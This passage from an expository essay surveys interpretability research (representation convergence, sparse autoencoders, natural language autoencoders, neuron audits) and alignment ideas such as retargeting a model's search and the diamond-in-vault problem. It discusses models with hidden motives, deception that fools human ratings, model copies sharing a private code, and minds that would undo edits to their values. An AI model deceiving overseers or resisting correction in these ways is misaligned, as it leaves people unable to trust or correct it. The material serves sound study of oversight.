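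According to the 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell still published some work on natural latents that year, but their main focus had moved. Wentworth still regards natural latents as a major foothold, arguably the only rigorous one so far, and expects to get a little more out of them. He describes the search for the next foothold as exploratory and doesn't yet have a clear idea of what it will look like. It could come from either the territory-first or the mind-first side, and he expects progress on one to make the other much easier. On the mind-first side, the closest he can offer is his older essay on the statistical mechanics of interfaces under selection pressure, which he says is probably not the right approach. He and Lorell don't appear to have announced a new foothold since.

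## What current interpretability tools show about networks' concepts

While Wentworth and Lorell continue their work, other researchers are already reading networks with tools that offer no guarantee about shared concepts. Some compare networks with each other or with human categories, so their results bear directly on convergence. Others describe one network's activations in human terms. Their results are weaker evidence of convergence, because a network could be easy to describe and still have concepts that no other network has, but they may be more useful to someone who has to check a particular model.

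### Do separate networks arrange the world alike?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Their best-known test uses about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. Let N_f(i) be the k items closest to item i according to the vision model, and N_g(i) the k closest according to the language model. The similarity of the two models is the average overlap between these neighbourhoods:

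m = (1/n) Σ |N_f(i) ∩ N_g(i)| / k

Two networks can use completely different coordinates and still score 1, because the measure looks only at which items end up near which.

Better language models scored higher against vision models, although nobody had trained the two kinds of model to agree. The highest score was about 0.16 with k = 10, which means the models shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. This was still well above the score of about 0.01 expected from random neighbourhoods. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

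Retests in 2026 weakened the result. Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that size alone can raise networks' similarity scores. When they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall layout disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours survived. Sophia Koepke and colleagues increased the number of items from about a thousand to millions. The agreement about neighbours then fell substantially, and the remaining agreement was mostly coarse. They also found that newer language models didn't seem to continue the upward trend.

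The drop is less damaging to natural latents than to the Platonic hypothesis. In this test the vision model sees only the picture and the language model sees only the caption, so they can agree only on information that both contain. Among a thousand assorted pictures, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog on a beach show other dogs and other beaches, and a caption is enough to find them. Among millions, the nearest neighbours show dogs in the same pose and the same light, which captions rarely mention. The pose isn't redundant over picture and caption, so the theory of natural latents gives no reason to expect the models to agree about it. The test loosely checks redundancy, without measuring it in bits, and doesn't check mediation.

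### Comparing concept hierarchies with human ones

Vision-language models such as CLIP have one encoder for pictures and another for text. Training pushes the two to give similar outputs for a picture and its own caption. This training comes close to a search for a redund over pictures and captions.

In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026), Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues tested whether 13 vision-language models group things as people do. They averaged each encoder's outputs over many examples of each class, such as cat, horse, ship and truck, then built a tree by repeatedly merging the two closest classes or groups. They named each branching point after the closest entry in WordNet, a large database of English words, and compared the trees with general-purpose ontologies written by hand.

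Schwalbe and colleagues found that, across four image datasets, the image encoders distinguished classes better, but the text encoders produced trees closer to human taxonomies. In one model, the image encoder grouped birds and deer under the label "avifaunal". More generally, they found a persistent trade-off between accuracy and resemblance to human taxonomies.

So the two encoders can match captions to pictures and still organise the classes differently. Training requires only that the right caption be closer to the picture than the wrong ones, which leaves many ways to arrange the classes. The result also supports the interpretability researchers who told Wentworth that text is closer to human concepts than images are. It fits poorly with the claim that human categories exist in the physical world for any learner to find.

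The study isn't decisive, though. A tree gives every class exactly one parent, but people often group things in several ways at once. For example, they might group birds with deer as animals that live in a wood. The study also tests neither naturality condition, since a branch can match a human taxonomy without explaining any dependence between observables.

### Sparse autoencoders

For several years, most attempts to find concepts inside language models relied on sparse autoencoders, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that concepts share neurons.

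A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

Each d is a fixed direction in activation space, called a feature, b is a constant, and each a is the strength of a feature on this particular input. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_m)

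where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and no strength can be negative. The first part rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises the use of many features at once, so on any input almost all the strengths are zero. A person or another AI model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and gives it a label.

An autoencoder's dictionary depends partly on the random weights its training starts from, which shouldn't happen if the dictionary were the network's own ontology. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across runs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* likewise describes different teams mapping the same AI and reporting different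 results.

Features that recur across runs are more likely to belong to the network, but recurrence isn't enough to show that they do. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and obtained features that looked about as interpretable as those of trained models, possibly because text already has this kind of structure and a random network preserves much of it. If so, a feature could appear in every run because of the structure of English rather than anything the network learned.

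A network may still have stable concepts even if the features found in it are unstable, because the dictionary may be cutting one object into arbitrary pieces. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve in a language model's activation space that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is at one end, "car" is further along and "wire" is at the other. A sparse autoencoder covered this curve with 23 features. Their labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and the names of parties in legal opinions, and none mentions rhyme. Another run might well cut the same curve in other places and produce a different list. This resembles Eisenstat's random walk, where two sensible summaries had no matching parts but described the same path.

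Goodfire prefers to look for the curve itself. In a simple demonstration, its researchers trained a model to predict the next picture of a car moving in a valley. The model's activations for different positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between the same two points, the picture became garbled or the car jumped to another place. This is good evidence that the model uses the curve to represent position. It is not evidence of mediation, because the researchers did not rule out that other activations also carry the position.

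Sparse autoencoders test neither mediation nor redundancy. Accurate rebuilding is somewhat related to mediation, because if a layer mediates and the dictionary rebuilds it perfectly, all the feature strengths together mediate too. But this applies to the whole dictionary and doesn't single out any feature. Sparsity has even less to do with redundancy. The temperature of a gas is an excellent natural latent but is never zero, so a tool that favours features which are usually zero is not especially likely to find it.

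### Turning activations into sentences

A dictionary limits a description to a fixed list of features, which somebody still has to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses two altered copies of the language model under study.

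1. Run the model on some text and record the activations h at one position, in one layer a little past the middle.
2. Insert h into the first copy, the verbaliser, in the place where a word would normally go, and ask for a description. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs, z.
3. Give only z to the second copy, the reconstructor, which has no layers beyond the one in question. It produces an estimate ĥ of the original activations.
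4. Use the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² to improve both copies. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same h, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

At first this didn't work, because the verbaliser had never met an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries of the preceding text, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

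FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The initial training on summaries gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score does not require the sentences to mean what they appear to mean, so two copies of a model could in principle come to use a private code. The initial training and a penalty on drifting too far from it discourage this, but we can only know whether a description is true by checking it.

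In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

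In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the reply.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, for instance, the verbaliser might name a king whom the text never mentions. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, such false claims usually fit the theme of the text, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring positions. They look for repeated themes in the output and distrust the details.

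This habit is an informal test of redundancy, because it means trusting whatever can be read from any of several activations. The test is weak because neighbouring positions have nearly the same preceding text. It also checks for redundancy across parts of the network's own state, whereas the translation theorem requires parts of the world that both Alice and the network can predict.

If the sentences determined h completely, they would mediate wherever h does. But an FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and squared error doesn't account for how important the missing information is. If a hidden motive accounts for 1% of the variance, a description could omit it and still have an FVE of 0.99. In a transformer, the activations at a single position need not mediate either.

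The researchers tested natural language autoencoders on a model that had been deliberately given a hidden motive. AI agents had to work out what was wrong with the model. Without its training data, agents with the autoencoders found the motive in only about 12% of cases, while agents with other tools found it in less than 3%. The task is harder and more realistic without the training data, because earlier successes depended on searching the data that had caused the problem.

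Readable descriptions are weak evidence that the network has human concepts, because the verbaliser is a language model that started from English summaries and will describe anything in English. If the network had a latent that matched no human concept, the verbaliser could replace it with the nearest familiar idea or leave it in the unexplained part, and either outcome would be hard to notice.

### One neuron, one main job

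In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that most of this machinery is unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped establish the view he now rejects. In his 2023 project at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, counted as interpretable even by the project's most generous measure.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. It responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which both have. In other cases, he thinks a neuron first detected one thing and then began to detect related things during training. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which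 doesn't contain "iy".

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

For language models, he reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit examines neuron poles, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on the cutoff below which weak activations are ignored, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

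In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few groups. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero on every token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

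Both figures need some care. If the model's usual error is 3 bits per token, a 2.9% rise adds nearly 0.09 bits per token, or almost 90 bits over a thousand tokens. That is small for a language model, but far more information than many of the latents in earlier examples contain. For the descriptions, suppose the 5% error rate is the same whether or not the neuron fires. If the neuron fires on one passage in a hundred, someone who applied the description to ordinary text would get about five false alarms for every correct detection.

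The zeroing experiment comes closest of these to a test of mediation, since it tests whether a small part of the network's state carries nearly all the information the predictions depend on. It doesn't establish mediation, because information can also pass from layer to layer without going through these neurons. It also tests a large set of neurons together, so even a perfect result wouldn't connect any single neuron to a human concept. Neither Goodfire publication tests redundancy in the sense the theorem requires. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

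### Objections to the neuron results

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting, but it did not significantly change his views. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His criticism seems fair, because an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things. A claim that a neuron has a single meaning therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, about which descriptions are allowed. The prediction tests help because vague descriptions give poor predictions.

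The jump from 1.7% to 90% is also misleading, because the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The newsletter thezvi makes this point while praising the work and criticizing the excitement around it as excessive. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a better comparison. On GPT-2 XL, the same model as in 2023, Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The network hasn't changed, so the difference comes entirely from better tools and a different standard, and it's hard to know how much each contributed.

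inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the zeroing test on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each had to keep for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, undivided models too, though in one of them only by a factor of 1.4.

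Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse if the count includes a group of neurons that is active on every token, which Goodfire's test left alone. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested the 90% claim itself. Cammarata would presumably reply that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Both could be true, in which case an auditor would have more neurons to interpret on every word, but each would be easier to interpret.

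Other doubts would remain even if he is right. Nanda worries, in *Hindustan Times*, that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This is the difficulty Ruthenis raised about dogs and their atoms, that information can be in a combination without being in any of its parts. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of a top model's workings is understood, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings carry over to those laboratories' unpublished models.

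Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. These talks are a reason to wait for independent replications before relying on the reception, though they don't count against the experiments.

The neurons' descriptions may be more informative about convergence than how clean the neurons are. One description that thezvi quotes from the essay is the feeling of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Anyone can understand this, but no language seems to have a word for it. The same is true of a V shape shared by cats and cars. The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that the network's units are the concepts people ordinarily use. If most neurons are like these two, the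 units can be described in human terms but are not those concepts.

Cammarata's experiments with size point to another limit. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. A researcher looking for a single car neuron in a larger network won't find one and has to combine the neurons for specific kinds to get the concept "car", as with the catalogue of tree types.

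### Does theory have to come first?

Some researchers think that nobody will find a network's ontology by trying one promising tool after another. They start from Wentworth's view that we don't get to choose the ontology. Every tool relies on guesses about the ontology. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that concepts are directions, that few of them are active at once, and that the sum of their strengths is the right thing to penalise. There is good evidence that the world is sparse in some sense, but hardly any for these specific assumptions.

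People who argue this way compare the guesser to somebody who draws a map of New York without looking at the city. Adjusting the map won't help, because it can be wrong in too many ways and a bad result shows only that the map is wrong. They also cite random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree is easy to read in principle, but the forests trained on real data were messy and hard to read.

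A researcher who builds networks with very few connections disputed the claim that a guess must be nearly right to be of any use, because sparse autoencoders would then have found only junk. The researcher thinks their features are closer to real concepts than neurons are, and that also requiring sparse connections makes the circuits simpler still. This should encourage anyone who believes in natural abstractions. If the right concepts are ones that many different learners arrive at, a tool that is only roughly right should find something close to them, and researchers can add constraints one at a time.

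This is a strong reply, and the theory-first side has to explain why convergence should hold for networks but fail for the tools that study them. Its best answer is that a light preference for sparsity changes a network little, while a heavy one badly harms its performance. One estimate is that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The researcher thought this pessimistic, and added that we would still learn a great deal from a fully readable model a hundred times behind the frontier.

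Cammarata also wants to start from experiments, but he disagrees with this researcher about the most basic question, whether neurons or dictionary features are the better units. Two camps of tool-builders have therefore studied similar networks and reached opposite conclusions. Both judge units largely by how well people can understand them, which favours whatever is convenient for the reader. The naturality conditions would be a more neutral standard. One could test which units mediate with the least surplus information, or which can be recovered from separate parts of the data. But the theory can't settle the dispute until someone measures this on a trained network.

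A biologist studying a language model for DNA expected to find a single neuron for a certain 22-letter pattern that reads the same on both strands. Instead, the biologist found a group of neurons, each active at one position in the pattern. A tool that looked for one direction per concept would have missed this. The most useful tool was a table of how similar the activations were at every pair of positions, which showed structure the biologist hadn't thought to look for. This supports the warning about guessing the ontology, but the biologist got around the problem by using a tool that made fewer assumptions rather than a theorem.

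Tools without a theory are already useful for finding faults. The malformed Russian training data was a real problem, and the researchers could confirm it without knowing whether the descriptions were natural latents. Ruling out a fault is much harder. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and uses a method that detects such a motive 12% of the time when one exists and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 47%.

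A theory could help most here, but the translation theorem wouldn't be enough. It guarantees that certain shared concepts are somewhere in the network, but it doesn't limit what else is there.

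## Using a model's concept as a target for its goals

Wentworth's plan needs only a suitable concept and a planning process that can be aimed at it, whereas an auditor has to rule out everything harmful in the network.

### The pointers problem

People cared about friends and trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth describes a person's values as a function u(Λ) of the latents in that person's world model. Nobody observes Λ directly, so people act on an estimate,

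E[u(Λ) | X]

where X is everything they have observed. A helpful AI should raise u(Λ) itself and not just the estimate.

Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way that the news ignores. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as one without the genocide. They rank a few other worlds low because the pictures show news broadcasts of mass graves. From these rankings, the AI may learn that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

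Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee most of the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their world model at all. A medieval farmer, for example, had no concept of genetic engineering. Watching what people do doesn't solve it either. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so their choices contain no information about how much they care.

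A latent may also refer to nothing. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, an AI that adopts the person's world model will make bad predictions, and an AI with a better model will have no variable for ghosts. Wentworth therefore thinks the conceptual difficulty lies less in the values than in the "pointers", the links between a person's latents and whatever they correspond to in the world or in another mind.

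Natural latents supply some of these links. If Alice's concept of a tree is natural over observables about which she and the AI make the same predictions, the translatability guarantee covers it. The guarantee doesn't cover the happiness of ghosts, because no two parts of the world each reveal it. But *Why Care About Natural Latents?* also requires the AI to build its own goals out of the matching concept, not merely keep track of "quoted human concepts", and no translation theorem can ensure that.

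### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes to do this directly, in three steps.

1. Find the model's internal concept for a suitable target. Candidates include human values, what the user intends, and corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction.
2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for plans that achieve the target.

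He expects the first step to be more like writing a description in the model's own internal language than picking a concept from a list. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express in that language than "human values".

The method works only if the model has concepts that engineers can build the target from, and if it plans by a general search whose goal they can replace. They also need tools that can find the concepts and the search, and nobody has such tools yet. If all this holds, the method removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that training gives a system a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Engineers still have to choose the right goal. According to a passage that a commenter quotes under *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth gives only about a 10% chance that ordinary training, in which developers reward a network in the obvious ways and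 fix problems as they appear, will be enough, although he expects the network to have the concepts.

Wentworth wouldn't want to try the method as it stands on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He offers it as a baseline, and argues that if either assumption fails, many more complicated alignment schemes probably fail too.

### Is there a general search to retarget?

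Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, doubts that retargeting would work. *Highlights* (2023) covers his exchange with Wentworth and a third researcher, Murphy. Shah's main argument is that a model has too little computation to compare every plan. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares ten and picks the best, most of the intelligence went into coming up with those ten, and the shortcuts that produced them may suit only the old goal. If so, the retargeted model would pick the best of ten irrelevant plans.

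Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised knowledge about winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but its judgements about which moves tend to win and its table of solved endgames would no longer help.

Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, a program solving a maze can first ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide, and this works for any starting point and any exit. He also describes someone he knows whose job, over a couple of years, included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and handling neighbours' complaints about a party. People evidently have a search process that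 accepts new targets all the time. Engineers would change only the "outermost call", the top-level goal, and the model could still generate smaller problems as before.

Shah accepted that a trained system could have this design and that retargeting might work on it, but he expects real systems to depend more on knowledge specific to their training, with search in a minor role. The job example also doesn't fully support Wentworth's argument, because the person took on those tasks to serve goals he already had, whereas retargeting has to replace the system's existing goals.

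### Fifty years on an island

A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubts that a mind stores its ultimate goal in any single place. People's values consist of habits, drives, principles and ways of settling conflicts among them, and each gets its meaning from the rest of the mind. The commenter expects the first general AI to be similarly messy.

The commenter tests the idea by imagining a person who will spend 50 years alone on a well-supplied island. A surgeon with perfect tools may edit the person's brain once, at the start, to make them spend a good part of those years on one particular open problem in algebraic number theory. The commenter thinks that after about a century of progress in neuroscience and philosophy, an edit might hold someone's attention on a problem for ten minutes. But over 50 years, the person will keep asking "why am I working on this?" The surgeon can't simply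 remove this habit of questioning, because a mathematician needs it to abandon dead ends and find better subproblems.

The commenter considers several ways around this. False memories of a promised reward might work, but anyone who could make them convincing for 50 years could probably offer a real reward. A small nudge might get Terence Tao to spend much more time on a famous problem close to his interests, but it wouldn't work for an obscure statement about unfamiliar objects. Converting the person to a religion in which the problem is sacred has both of these problems.

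The best reply, from another commenter, is that people can make plans for goals they don't have. Someone who asks "what would I do if I wanted the opposite?" gets plans that aren't much worse than usual. Planning ability must therefore be largely separate from goals, at least over short periods, and an edit that kept someone inside the hypothetical would by itself redirect much of that ability. People also solve hard problems by turning them into other problems, so the planning machinery has to accept new targets constantly.

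After a few hours' thought, the first commenter became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, as long as losing about nine-tenths of the person's effort was acceptable, and thought repeated edits were more promising than a single one. Each side seems right about the timescale it has in mind. If engineers give a system short tasks and restart it after each one, they need only the ten-minute kind of control. The island is a better model for a system that acts on its own for years, where a wrong goal would do the most harm.

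### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

Even if a model's goal can be replaced perfectly, the model still needs a suitable concept to use as the new goal. The commenter who doubted that love and humour are natural for an AI adds that copying today's concepts wouldn't be enough, because how people's values change as they learn and reflect also depends on how their minds work. The target would then have to be something like what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which alignment researchers call coherent extrapolated volition. The commenter doubts that a model would learn this concept without being taught it, and can't see how anyone would direct a search toward it.

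One answer is that a model that predicts people needs variables for whatever drives their behaviour. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's account of where he and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree, compares this to predicting students' mistakes in mathematics, which is much easier for someone who knows the right answer. People often try and fail to explain what they would value on reflection, and a clear concept of what they mean would help to predict their next words. Representing love and humour would therefore improve the model's predictions even if it has neither. The commenter doesn't expect the model to share the values it represents, so an engineer would still have to connect them to its goals.

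Wentworth separates values from their inputs, the things people care about. In a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he puts the probability that these inputs are natural at 85% or higher, but he is less sure about the concept of "human values" itself. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that even if matching concepts exist, they could be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept of a friend may be good enough for predicting a conversation, but a powerful planner would look for whatever scores highest on it, which could easily be something no person would call a friend.

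### How alien could the concepts be?

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in his list of reasons to expect disaster from AI that such a system is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His comment on Wentworth's post is more moderate. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours less well when they are about what one can do with things, and least well when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". An AI might instead have categories for how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem, and none that corresponds to human effort. He regards both human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective.

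Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right at perhaps 10–20%. If so, he thinks nearly every technical approach to alignment fails, because a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the system. His extreme example is an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could hold a conversation by calculating which sounds from its loudspeaker lead to which results, and would never need a human concept.

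A reader asked why this would matter if the AI could still predict whether people would accept a plan. Another commenter answered that the prediction is reliable only while there is a real person to predict. When nobody will judge the result, the AI has to rely on some internal stand-in for a person, and training tested that stand-in only in cases where people were present.

As one commenter argues, an AI that couldn't grasp human concepts at all couldn't learn from human science, so it would have to rediscover physics by slow experiment. The quantum-field AI avoids this only by doing an impossible amount of computation. Wentworth doesn't expect such a system either and says he is playing devil's advocate.

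Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives a more plausible version of Yudkowsky's view, in which a powerful AI will understand people perfectly well but will need a different ontology to predict the world much better than they do. If so, the translation theorem's assumption of equal predictions may not hold. But better predictions don't always displace old concepts. When physicists explained gases in terms of molecules, temperature remained a good summary.

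Both men expect an AI's concept of electrons to match the human one, and neither expects ordinary training to point an AI reliably at a chosen goal. They disagree more about the other concepts a target might need. Wentworth concedes that an AI would use "easy to understand" very differently from a person, even if it needed the concept to predict people. He hopes to avoid most such concepts at first by using AI for hard science and engineering, and he suspects that corrigibility may not be reflective after all.

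### Being good and seeming good

If the model does have a natural concept of a good outcome, it may well have an equally natural concept of an outcome that seems good, whether or not it is, because that concept also helps to predict what people say and do. An engineer can't use naturality to choose between the two concepts, and can't use people's ratings either, because they record how things seem. If a thousand rated outcomes include ten successful deceptions, the concept "seems good" will fit all the ratings, and "good" will fit only 990.

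Abram Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), shows that even with a perfect model of human judgement, a search for the option people would rate highest finds the one that looks best to them, which may not be the best one. A stronger search makes this worse because it is more likely to find the rare terrible options that people would rate highly.

An engineer could separate "good" from "seems good but isn't" by adding cases in which people discovered the deception later. This seems the most practical reply, but it covers only deceptions that somebody eventually recognises. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work guesses that the size of activations may also help. Training changes a weight more if the activation feeding into it is larger, so if "good" has much larger activations than "seems good but isn't", training would tend to attach the goal to "good".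 This is testable, and the reader expects the approach to work better for concepts such as "diamond" than for human values.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) used a diamond to illustrate this problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the task of getting a model to report the information it holds internally. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. The AI's internal model predicts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the internal model may represent the theft, but the people will see nothing wrong.

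ARC considers training a second system, the reporter, to read the AI's internals and answer "is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. A reporter will do well on those cases if it translates what the AI knows, or if it works out what a person watching the camera would believe. These two methods give different answers only when the camera is wrong. ARC's worst case is an ontology mismatch. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* quotes a passage describing one, in which people think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms and the void.

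The redundancy condition limits which concepts can be natural latents. Let X1 be the morning's footage and X2 the afternoon's. "The camera shows a diamond" is redundant over X1 and X2 because either one reveals it, but the diamond's actual presence is not redundant if a good enough fake is possible. Suppose the fakes are perfect and the diamond is missing in one of every hundred cases where the footage looks normal. Normal-looking footage then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, no matter how much footage there is.

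That looks like a small redundancy error, but all of it comes from the theft, which is what the owner cares about. The error also depends on how often fakes occur, so a concept can be almost perfectly natural until somebody optimises for it. If an AI searches for plans that keep a diamond on the screen, and fakes come to make up half the cases, the error rises to a full bit.

A different choice of observables gets closer to what the owner means. If X1 and X2 are the two halves of the diamond's usual resting place, either half is enough to tell whether the diamond is there. The theorem requires Alice to agree with the AI about the probabilities of the observables, but she doesn't have to look at the observables herself. One reader suggested that the AI could therefore gather evidence about parts of the world that people can't see, and people could then work out their own latent from its internals.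 That is essentially what ARC wants from a reporter. But an AI with more evidence makes different predictions from Alice's, and Wentworth warned the reader that the theory isn't robust to such differences.

Some things people care about may have no suitable observables. Wentworth says he might want a person who went missing ten years ago to live out a happy life, even though he may never find out whether they did. A smiling face may be a fixed grin, so more pictures of the person wouldn't settle whether they are happy. Perhaps two separate parts of a brain would each reveal happiness, but nobody has shown this, and people cared about happiness before they knew what brains did.

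### When the model keeps learning

A check that Alice's concept matches the model's covers only the model as it was at the time. Wentworth expects engineers to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when the search is only partly formed. He also wants the AI to handle changes in its ontology competently, because the target may otherwise lose its meaning.

Learning new facts can't break the constraint behind an exact redund, f1(X1) = f2(X2), as long as the model considered those facts possible, but it can break mediation. In the example of the dealer's red and blue decks, suppose Bob learns that one of the two cards is an ace and the other is a king. Either card still reveals the colour, but now it also reveals the other card's rank, so the colour no longer mediates. The new natural latent contains 2 bits, the colour and which card is the ace. Alice's old concept survives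 as part of this larger one, and anyone who had defined a goal using Bob's whole latent would have to separate out the colour again.

Approximate concepts have weaker protection. If Alice's redundancy error is ε and the model then learns something that had probability p, the new error can be as large as ε/p. If ε is 0.01 bits and p is 0.001, the bound is 10 bits, which is too loose to be of much use.

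A model's constraint can also turn out to be false. If the dealer owns a deck with both red and blue backs, one card no longer reveals the colour of the other. "The colour of the deck" then has no clear meaning for Alice either, and an AI cannot learn from any translation what she would want instead. Human concepts sometimes fail like this, as the concept of ghosts did, but many survive. A commenter who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalls that Yudkowsky was the more optimistic of the two about this problem. He thought the idea of carbon atoms in a diamond was stable, and that a mind was no more likely to lose it than to forget how to ride a bike.

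Even if the concept survives further training, the training can move it to other activations, leaving the goal attached to something else. The commenter who proposed the island adds that some minds would notice an edit to their values and try to undo it. Engineers might also have very little time to check for these problems, since an AI that could do a hundred years' worth of human research in a month would do more than three years of it every day.
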